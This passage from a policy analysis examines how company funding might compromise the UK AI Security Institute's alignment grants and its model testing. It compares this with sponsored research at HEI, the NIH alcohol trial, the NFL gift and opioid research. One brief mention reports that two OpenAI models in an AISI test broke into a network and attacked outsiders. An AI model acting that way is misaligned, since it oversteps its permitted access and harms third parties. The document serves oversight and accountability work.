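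The public often can't find out which models AISI has tested. In January 2026 an MP or peer asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute early access to their latest models, as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on testing. If a company refused access, or AISI tested a model and published nothing, the public might never know.

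### Models from companies outside the fund

The public record doesn't suggest that AISI favours its funders over companies that have paid nothing, though it allows only a rough comparison. The OECD lists Google DeepMind and Meta among the developers whose models AISI evaluates. Yet since the fund opened, no title or summary on AISI's blog has named a model from Google, Meta or xAI, whereas several have named OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Google's models may appear in AISI's broader studies, but Google hasn't had the kind of headline that OpenAI got in September.

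This doesn't mean that AISI is biased against its funders. techUK (2024), a trade association for British technology companies, explained that AISI would choose models according to their estimated risk, and OpenAI and Anthropic make some of the most capable models. AISI may also have agreements with some companies about what it can publish, and these would affect the record more than any grant.

AISI has also reported on three Chinese models whose developers are not backers of the fund. It found that Kimi K3 was behind the leading American closed models in cyber capability, and that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Comparing these results with the September report on GPT-6 Astra can't reveal a double standard, because they measure skill and that report measured misconduct.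 The results are also mixed, since the American companies are still ahead but their lead is shrinking.

A fair comparison would put models from funders and non-funders through the same test and publish all the scores together. AISI could do this, because it expects to test other companies' models on the network that OpenAI's two models broke into. Running the September simulation on Google's and Anthropic's latest models would be even more useful, because readers could compare how often a funder's and a non-funder's model attacked outsiders, and would notice if either result went unpublished.

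### Safeguards

AISI already has parts of several safeguards. The table covers only what is public, and it may have stricter internal rules.

| Safeguard | What exists | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Separate staff | The alignment team supports grantees, while the cyber and red teams publish most of the model tests; all work under one director | A written rule that keeps testers out of fundraising and grant decisions |
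| Published gift terms | The standard agreement between DSIT and grantees | The agreements with OpenAI and the other company donors |
| Register of contributions | A list of backers, with sums for only a few | The amount, form, date and route of every contribution |
| Declarations of interest | Short biographies of senior staff | Their shares in AI companies, recent employers and rules on moving to a developer |
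| Rules on publishing tests | Individual reports, when AISI decides to release them | A yearly count of tests, reports and withheld findings for each developer |

The first three measures would deal cheaply with most of the concern about cash. A register should include money that bypasses DSIT, or it could miss OpenAI's grant. Separating the staff would help less than it seems to, because the director is responsible for both the fund and the tests. A body outside the institute, such as a parliamentary committee, could check each year that no donor had received special treatment.

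The yearly count would do more, because it is the only item in the table that covers what AISI leaves unpublished. For each developer, AISI could state how many models it had tested, how many reports it had released, and how many findings it had held back for security reasons or because the company objected. Publishing these counts months after the tests would not give attackers useful details or amount to the running commentary that ministers want to avoid.

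None of these safeguards would stop a developer that disliked the count from offering less access. Only a legal right to test models before release would do that. If Parliament gave AISI that right, the institute would depend much less on the companies' goodwill, but it would also be closer to a regulator. Companies would then have far more to gain from a lenient report, and it would be much harder to justify letting AISI run a fund that they help to pay for.

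## Whether a neutral administrator keeps sponsors out: evidence from other industries

AISI could avoid some of these conflicts by handing the fund to an administrator that doesn't test the backers' models. Public bodies and companies in other fields have tried similar arrangements, and four American cases give some idea of how well they work. In two of them, a foundation stood between the sponsors and the scientists, but the sponsors got close to decisions they should have had no part in. Those two cases are famous because they went wrong, so they are more useful for understanding how joint funding fails than for estimating how often it fails.

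### The Health Effects Institute

In the late 1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the car industry distrusted each other's research on exhaust fumes. The law required manufacturers to test the health effects of their vehicles' emissions, but the results did not settle the dispute. In *Building Trusted Science To Inform Often Controversial Decisions*, the Health Effects Institute (HEI) calls this a period of "dueling, defensive science". The EPA's administrator and the companies' chief executives eventually agreed to pay for an institute that neither side would control, and HEI opened in 1980.

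Carmakers and the EPA both had something to gain. Few people outside the industry would have believed a carmaker's own study that found a new fuel harmless, so a company that expected that result needed someone else to do the study. The EPA needed research that would hold up if the industry's lawyers challenged it.

HEI gets half its core funding from the EPA and half from vehicle makers. The EPA's grant for 2015 to 2020 was $25 million, or about $5 million a year, according to the agency's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019). Many companies share the other half. GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted 24 contributing manufacturers in its 1986 review, *Air Quality Standards*. If they had all paid the same, HEI could easily have survived losing any one of them, because each would have supplied about 2% of its budget, compared with the 21% of the Alignment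 Project's funding that OpenAI supplied.

HEI has an independent board and two committees of scientists. The research committee writes the calls for proposals, picks the studies and supervises them, while a separate committee handles review. This split serves the same purpose as AISI's rule keeping sponsors off its panel. HEI Energy, a sister programme on oil and gas development, copied the arrangement. HEI also publishes its reviewers' commentary in the same document as the researchers' report.

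The Health Effects Institute (HEI) says it has funded more than 390 projects and published more than 275 reports. Its sponsors have some power, since HEI consults them about its plans and either the government or the companies could stop paying. But a company that disliked one study could avoid paying for it only by leaving the whole programme.

### The Six Cities reanalysis

HEI's best-known test came from a study it had not funded. In 1993, Harvard researchers published a study that had followed 8,111 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. After adjusting for smoking and other differences, they found that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one. Death rates tracked levels of fine particles, which come from engines, power stations and other kinds of burning. A much larger study using American Cancer Society data also found a link,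 though a weaker one.

The EPA relied on both studies when it set its first limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups disputed the findings and demanded the raw data, which Harvard would not release because it had promised the participants confidentiality. A reanalysis by industry or the EPA would have persuaded few people on the other side of the dispute, so Harvard and the American Cancer Society asked HEI to organise one.

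HEI appointed an expert panel to oversee the work and chose a team led by Daniel Krewski at the University of Ottawa. The team first checked samples of the data against original questionnaires and death certificates, and repeated the original calculations. It then tried other statistical methods and added factors that the first researchers had left out, to see whether the link with pollution would disappear. A different group of HEI reviewers assessed the report.

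The reanalysis, published in 2000, largely confirmed the original results. Krewski's team put the difference in death rates between the most and least polluted cities at 28%, against Harvard's 26%. The team also found complications, including a weaker link between pollution and deaths among better-educated people and, in the cancer society's data, a link between deaths and sulphur dioxide.

HEI published a result that supported tighter limits on pollution while carmakers were paying half of its core costs, which is good evidence that the carmakers did not control it. The result is weaker evidence that HEI was independent of the EPA, which got the answer it wanted. The reanalysis used the original data, so it could not correct for anything the Harvard researchers had failed to measure. The political argument also continued, and in 2013 a committee of the House of Representatives was still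 trying to get the data by subpoena.

### The alcohol trial

The Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health trial was meant to settle whether a daily drink protects the heart. Older studies suggested that light drinkers were healthier than non-drinkers, but some of the non-drinkers may have quit drinking because they were ill. The trial would avoid this problem by randomly assigning 7,800 people to have one drink a day or to abstain.

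The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, ran the Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial through its National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism (NIAAA). According to Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology's *NIH Ending Funding for Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial* (2018), the NIAAA expected to pay $20 million over ten years, and private donors had promised $67.7 million. Five drinks companies (Anheuser-Busch InBev, Carlsberg, Diageo, Heineken and Pernod Ricard) gave the private money to the Foundation for the NIH, a nonprofit that raises private funds for NIH research and is supposed to keep donors away from the science.

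By then, the donors had been in contact with researchers and NIAAA officials for years. In *Alcohol Industry Involvement in the Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial*, Mitchell, Lesch and McCambridge (2020) analysed emails between the three groups from 2013 to 2015. Two researchers first approached Diageo in 2013. Other companies and trade associations later joined the discussions, and the International Center for Alcohol Policies, an industry-funded body, collected their questions.

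The companies asked about nearly every part of the design, including whether the trial would count breast cancer among its outcomes, whether it would exclude women with a family history of the disease, which countries it would cover and how the researchers would present bad news. One executive suggested a narrower age range. Mitchell and colleagues don't identify any feature that changed at a company's request, so the companies may have dictated very little of the design.

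Officials at the US National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism (NIAAA) thought the alcohol trial probably couldn't go ahead without company money, so they and the researchers had to describe a trial the companies would want to fund. One researcher told the industry that "one of the important findings will be showing that moderate drinking is safe". NIAAA officials said the trial could provide the evidence needed for alcohol to be "recommended as part of a healthy diet", according to BMJ's *$100m alcohol study is cancelled amid pro-industry “bias”* (2018).

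The trial's design suited that sales pitch. Scientists who later reviewed it for NIH concluded that it could have shown benefits while missing harms, because it had too few participants, followed for too short a time, to reveal much about cancer, and its main outcome left out heart failure.

Some invented but plausible figures show how this could happen. Of 7,800 participants, about 1,950 might be women assigned to drink and another 1,950 women assigned to abstain. Suppose that 2% of the abstainers, or 39 women, develop breast cancer during the trial, and that a daily drink raises the risk by a tenth. The drinkers would then have about 43 cases. Chance alone would produce a gap of nine or more about a third of the time, so nobody could tell whether drinking caused the four extra cases. Heart disease and diabetes are much more common than breast cancer in older people, so a benefit would be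 easier to detect. The researchers could therefore report every number honestly and still give the public too favourable a picture of drinking.

Industry executives also used the emails to obtain a list of people attending a scientific symposium, and to raise official dietary advice and an unrelated grant on alcohol sales with NIAAA staff. The industry was paying partly for the NIAAA's name, so executives wanted assurance that it would have a central role in the trial, which would make other scientists more likely to accept the findings.

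The New York Times reported on the contacts in March 2018. NIH suspended the trial in May and announced its end in June. By then the trial had enrolled 105 people, and NIH and the donors had spent $15.8 million, or about $150,000 per participant. Anheuser-Busch InBev had withdrawn its $15 million commitment a few days before the June announcement (Williams, *Anheuser-Busch Won’t Fund Controversial NIH Alcohol Study*). The researchers stood by the scientific integrity of their decisions.

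NIH's investigators cleared the foundation. They found that a few NIAAA employees had broken the rules on seeking gifts and on fair competition before the foundation became involved. The foundation could keep donors away from the trial only once it was handling the money, and by then the donors, officials and researchers had been discussing the design for months. An administrator brought in this late can do its job properly and still administer a biased project.

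The competition for the grant was unfair for a related reason. NIH (2018) found that two or three researchers who had helped shape the call for proposals then became the trial's leaders. Other scientists could apply, but they had to compete against these researchers.

### The National Football League's gift

In 2012 the National Football League (NFL) pledged $30 million to the same foundation for research on brain injuries. NIH's reviewers later chose Robert Stern of Boston University to lead a seven-year study costing about $16 million. Doctors could confirm chronic traumatic encephalopathy, a brain disease associated with repeated blows to the head, only after death, and Stern wanted to find a way to diagnose it in living people. He had criticised the league and opposed the terms of its legal settlement with former players.

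League representatives raised objections with NIH, questioning whether Stern was impartial and whether the league had agreed to support this kind of study. NIH did not change its decision and paid for the study itself.

In May 2016 the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce reported, after an investigation, that the league had improperly tried to influence the selection and that members of its medical committee had played an inappropriate part in it. They criticised the foundation for failing as an intermediary but credited NIH's leaders with protecting the review. *House report NFL attempted to influence brain injury study*, an article on the league's website, quotes Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, as saying that the league had used its "unrestricted gift as leverage to steer funding away from one of its critics".

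The league rejected the allegations, saying it had raised its concerns through the appropriate channels. It also complained that the report accused its medical advisers without anyone having spoken to them. But Walter Koroshetz, who directed the NIH institute responsible for the grant, told investigators that he knew of no other case of a private donor trying to intervene in grant selection, ABC7 News reported.

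The congressional findings came from Democratic staff, and Republicans saw the affair differently. Fainaru-Wada and Fainaru (2016), in *GOP seeks review of claims NFL tried to sway concussion study*, reported that the committee's Republican leaders asked a government inspector to examine whether NIH and the foundation had followed their own procedures. In their letter, the leaders suggested that NIH officials had themselves engaged with the league throughout the process. If so, the league might reasonably have thought that NIH wanted its opinion.

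A donor can also have a valid objection to an investigator. If Stern had had a serious conflict of interest, NIH would have needed to know, whoever pointed it out. The problem was that the league could back its objection by withholding money it had not yet paid. NIH could have ignored any other critic without having to find $16 million elsewhere.

NIH could ignore the league because it had a large budget of its own. A smaller public body might have picked the second-best proposal without outsiders ever finding out. The partnership expired in 2017 with about $16 million of the league's $30 million unspent.

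### Opioid research without company cash

In early 2018, NIH faced a harder decision over a planned programme on pain and addiction. The government and drug companies were each expected to contribute about $200 million, according to Williams in *NIH Won’t Use Industry Money for Opioid Research Initiative*. The case for a partnership was strong because companies owned data from old trials, as well as experimental drugs that had proved safe in people but that nobody was developing. Some of these drugs might treat pain without causing addiction.

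However, the lecture abstract *Maintaining trustworthiness in NIH public-private partnerships* explained that several of the companies made opioids and that state attorneys general were suing them for allegedly promoting the addiction crisis. Contributing to the cure could have helped their reputations while they were being sued. A working group on the ethics of the plan recommended that NIH use only government money.

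In the *Statement on public-private partnerships* (2018), NIH director Francis Collins accepted the recommendation. NIH would decline cash from the companies but continue to discuss sharing data and dormant drugs. Collins also agreed that NIH should verify whatever the companies donated and set up suitable oversight for each project.

This split makes sense because the government could replace the companies' cash but could not easily replace a drug that only one company owned. Congress had just given NIH an extra $500 million for opioid research. In-kind contributions still carry risks, because a company can choose which data to share, but NIH accepted those risks only for things it couldn't buy. An AI fund that followed the same reasoning would turn down money and cloud credits before it turned down access to unreleased models.

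In the opioid case, NIH decided that even a well-run partnership would look compromised if its sponsors were in court over the problem they were paying to solve. NIH never took the companies' money, so the case doesn't show that the money would have biased the research. An AI fund would face a similar choice if a backer were being sued over the harm that a project was meant to study.

### What drug trials show about sponsorship

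Single cases can't reveal how often company money changes results. For that, researchers compare large numbers of studies. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and four colleagues, combined 75 papers that had compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies paid for in other ways. (Cochrane is an international network that reviews medical evidence.)

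The main measure is a risk ratio. A ratio of 1 means both groups of studies were equally likely to have a given outcome, and a ratio of 1.27 means company-sponsored studies were 27% more likely to have it.

| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the sponsor's product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 | Moderate |
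| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 | Low |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 | Very low |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 | Not given |

If 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64 out of 100 company-sponsored studies would. If 50 of the independent studies reached favourable overall conclusions, about 67 of the sponsored ones would. The figure for harms is too uncertain to be useful, because the true ratio between the two groups could be well below 1 or nearly 3.

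Cochrane found no difference between company-sponsored studies and others in how they randomised patients, followed them up or selected outcomes to report. The company-sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who got which treatment. The reviewers therefore attributed the favourable results to biases that these standard checks miss. For example, a company might test its drug against a weak dose of a rival but run the trial impeccably. The alcohol trial had the same kind of fault, because it was too short to detect cancer however well it randomised participants.

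The review is imperfect evidence that company money would have a similar effect in any fund. In many drug trials, the manufacturer designs the study, employs the people who run it and owns the product. A company that pays a fifth of a joint fund doesn't automatically have any of these powers. The review includes both studies that companies ran and studies they partly funded, and its pooled figures don't separate out those that a neutral body administered. If the funding effect is smaller or absent in those studies, the averages wouldn't show it.

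Companies may also pay for trials mainly when they already expect a drug to work, so some of the gap could reflect good guesses about which drugs to test. The mismatch between results and conclusions is harder to explain this way, because even when a drug works, there is no reason to describe the results more favorably than they justify.

### The rules that mattered

The four cases differ in who paid, when the sponsors got involved and whether they could keep their money back.

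| Case | Public share of the money | Contact with sponsors before the award | Could sponsors hold money back? | Who was in charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health Effects Institute | Half the core budget | On broad plans; committees choose the studies | Only by leaving the whole programme | An independent board |
| Alcohol trial | Just under a quarter | Extensive, including on the design | Yes, and one did | NIAAA, with a foundation handling the gifts |
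| NFL gift | NIH paid for the disputed study | Objections to the chosen investigator | Yes | NIH, with the same foundation |
| Opioid programme | All the cash | On data and drugs | No cash to hold back | NIH |

Four cases can't establish how much each rule contributed, particularly because HEI adopted several at once. But the alcohol and football cases show fairly precisely where the protection failed.

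The evidence most clearly supports barring sponsors from any contact with officials or applicants about a call or a study's design before the awards. This rule would have prevented most of what went wrong with the alcohol trial. Afterwards, NIH decided that outside researchers should not help to write calls, that advisers should discuss planned calls in open session, and that staff proposing a partnership should disclose their earlier dealings with donors. It did not try to ban all contact, because its scientists sometimes need a company's drug or expertise. NIH also planned to keep a central record of partnerships that one of its institutes had refused for reasons such as reputation, so that a rejected donor couldn't simply try another institute.

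Commitments that a sponsor can't withdraw would have helped most in the football case. If the league had paid the full $30 million into a locked account before NIH invited applications, with an independent trustee to release it, the league could still have complained about Stern, but it couldn't have withheld any of the money if NIH kept him. Calling a gift "unrestricted" gives much less protection if the donor still holds the money. However, a company may give less to a locked account because it can't stop paying for a programme that turns out badly.

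Equal public money is valuable mainly because it lets the public body turn sponsors down. NIH could refuse the league and the opioid makers, whereas the NIAAA needed more than three dollars from the drinks industry for each one of its own and acted as if it could not refuse. The share does not have to be 50%, because a public body that pays 30% but could run a smaller programme alone is in a stronger position than one that pays 60% of a trial that can't be scaled down. Alignment grants are easier to scale down than trials. A fund that loses a donor can make 48 awards instead of 60, while a trial that loses most of its participants may be useless.

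An independent board matters because somebody has to enforce these rules when doing so is inconvenient. In the alcohol case, the officials who were supposed to protect the competition for the grant were also trying to raise the money. HEI's scientists don't have to win over a sponsor for each study, and its reviewers didn't pick the project. But an independent board isn't enough if it joins after the study has been designed. The Foundation for the NIH was independent of the drinks companies and still received a trial that other people had already designed with the companies in mind.

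### How alignment research differs

An alcohol company knew what it wanted the trial to find, but in most alignment projects no result clearly favours the sponsor. If a mathematician proves that a certain kind of oversight works only under narrow conditions, it isn't obvious whether OpenAI should welcome the result. Researchers who wanted to repeat Cochrane's comparison for alignment would first have to define a favourable result, which they could not do for much of the field. Company influence is therefore more likely to affect which questions researchers ask than which results they get.

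Some projects could produce a result that favours a company sponsor. A study might test whether a named company's safety filter works, compare several developers' models or examine whether current training methods will fail on more capable systems. A fund could pay for such projects entirely with public or philanthropic money, which is easy to arrange in a shared pipeline.

Bias would also be harder to detect in these projects than in medicine. Drug researchers usually have to register a trial's main outcome in advance, so a reader can check whether they changed it. Alignment researchers can often choose the model, the test and the definition of success as they go along. If a team tried five tests of a monitoring tool and published the best two, readers would have little way of finding out. Registering the main test before the experiment would take almost no effort, at least for projects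 that evaluate an existing product or method.

Unlike the drinks companies, AI companies have one reason to want the truth. A brewer can sell beer whether or not it protects the heart, but a developer that relies on a faulty method of controlling its own agents could suffer serious losses. It therefore benefits from learning of the fault early, though it may prefer to learn of it in private. This makes a developer less likely to want the research to be wrong, but gives it no particular reason to want a bad result published.

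HEI's balance would be hard to copy for a different reason. Carmakers and the EPA tended to want opposite answers, so each had a reason to watch for bias in the other's favour. The governments and companies behind the AI funds have more in common, because both want people to trust and use AI. Equal contributions protect much less against bias when both sponsors hope for the same answer. To get the same mutual scrutiny, a fund would need a contributor that loses money if developers are too optimistic, such as an insurer that pays for accidents caused by AI.
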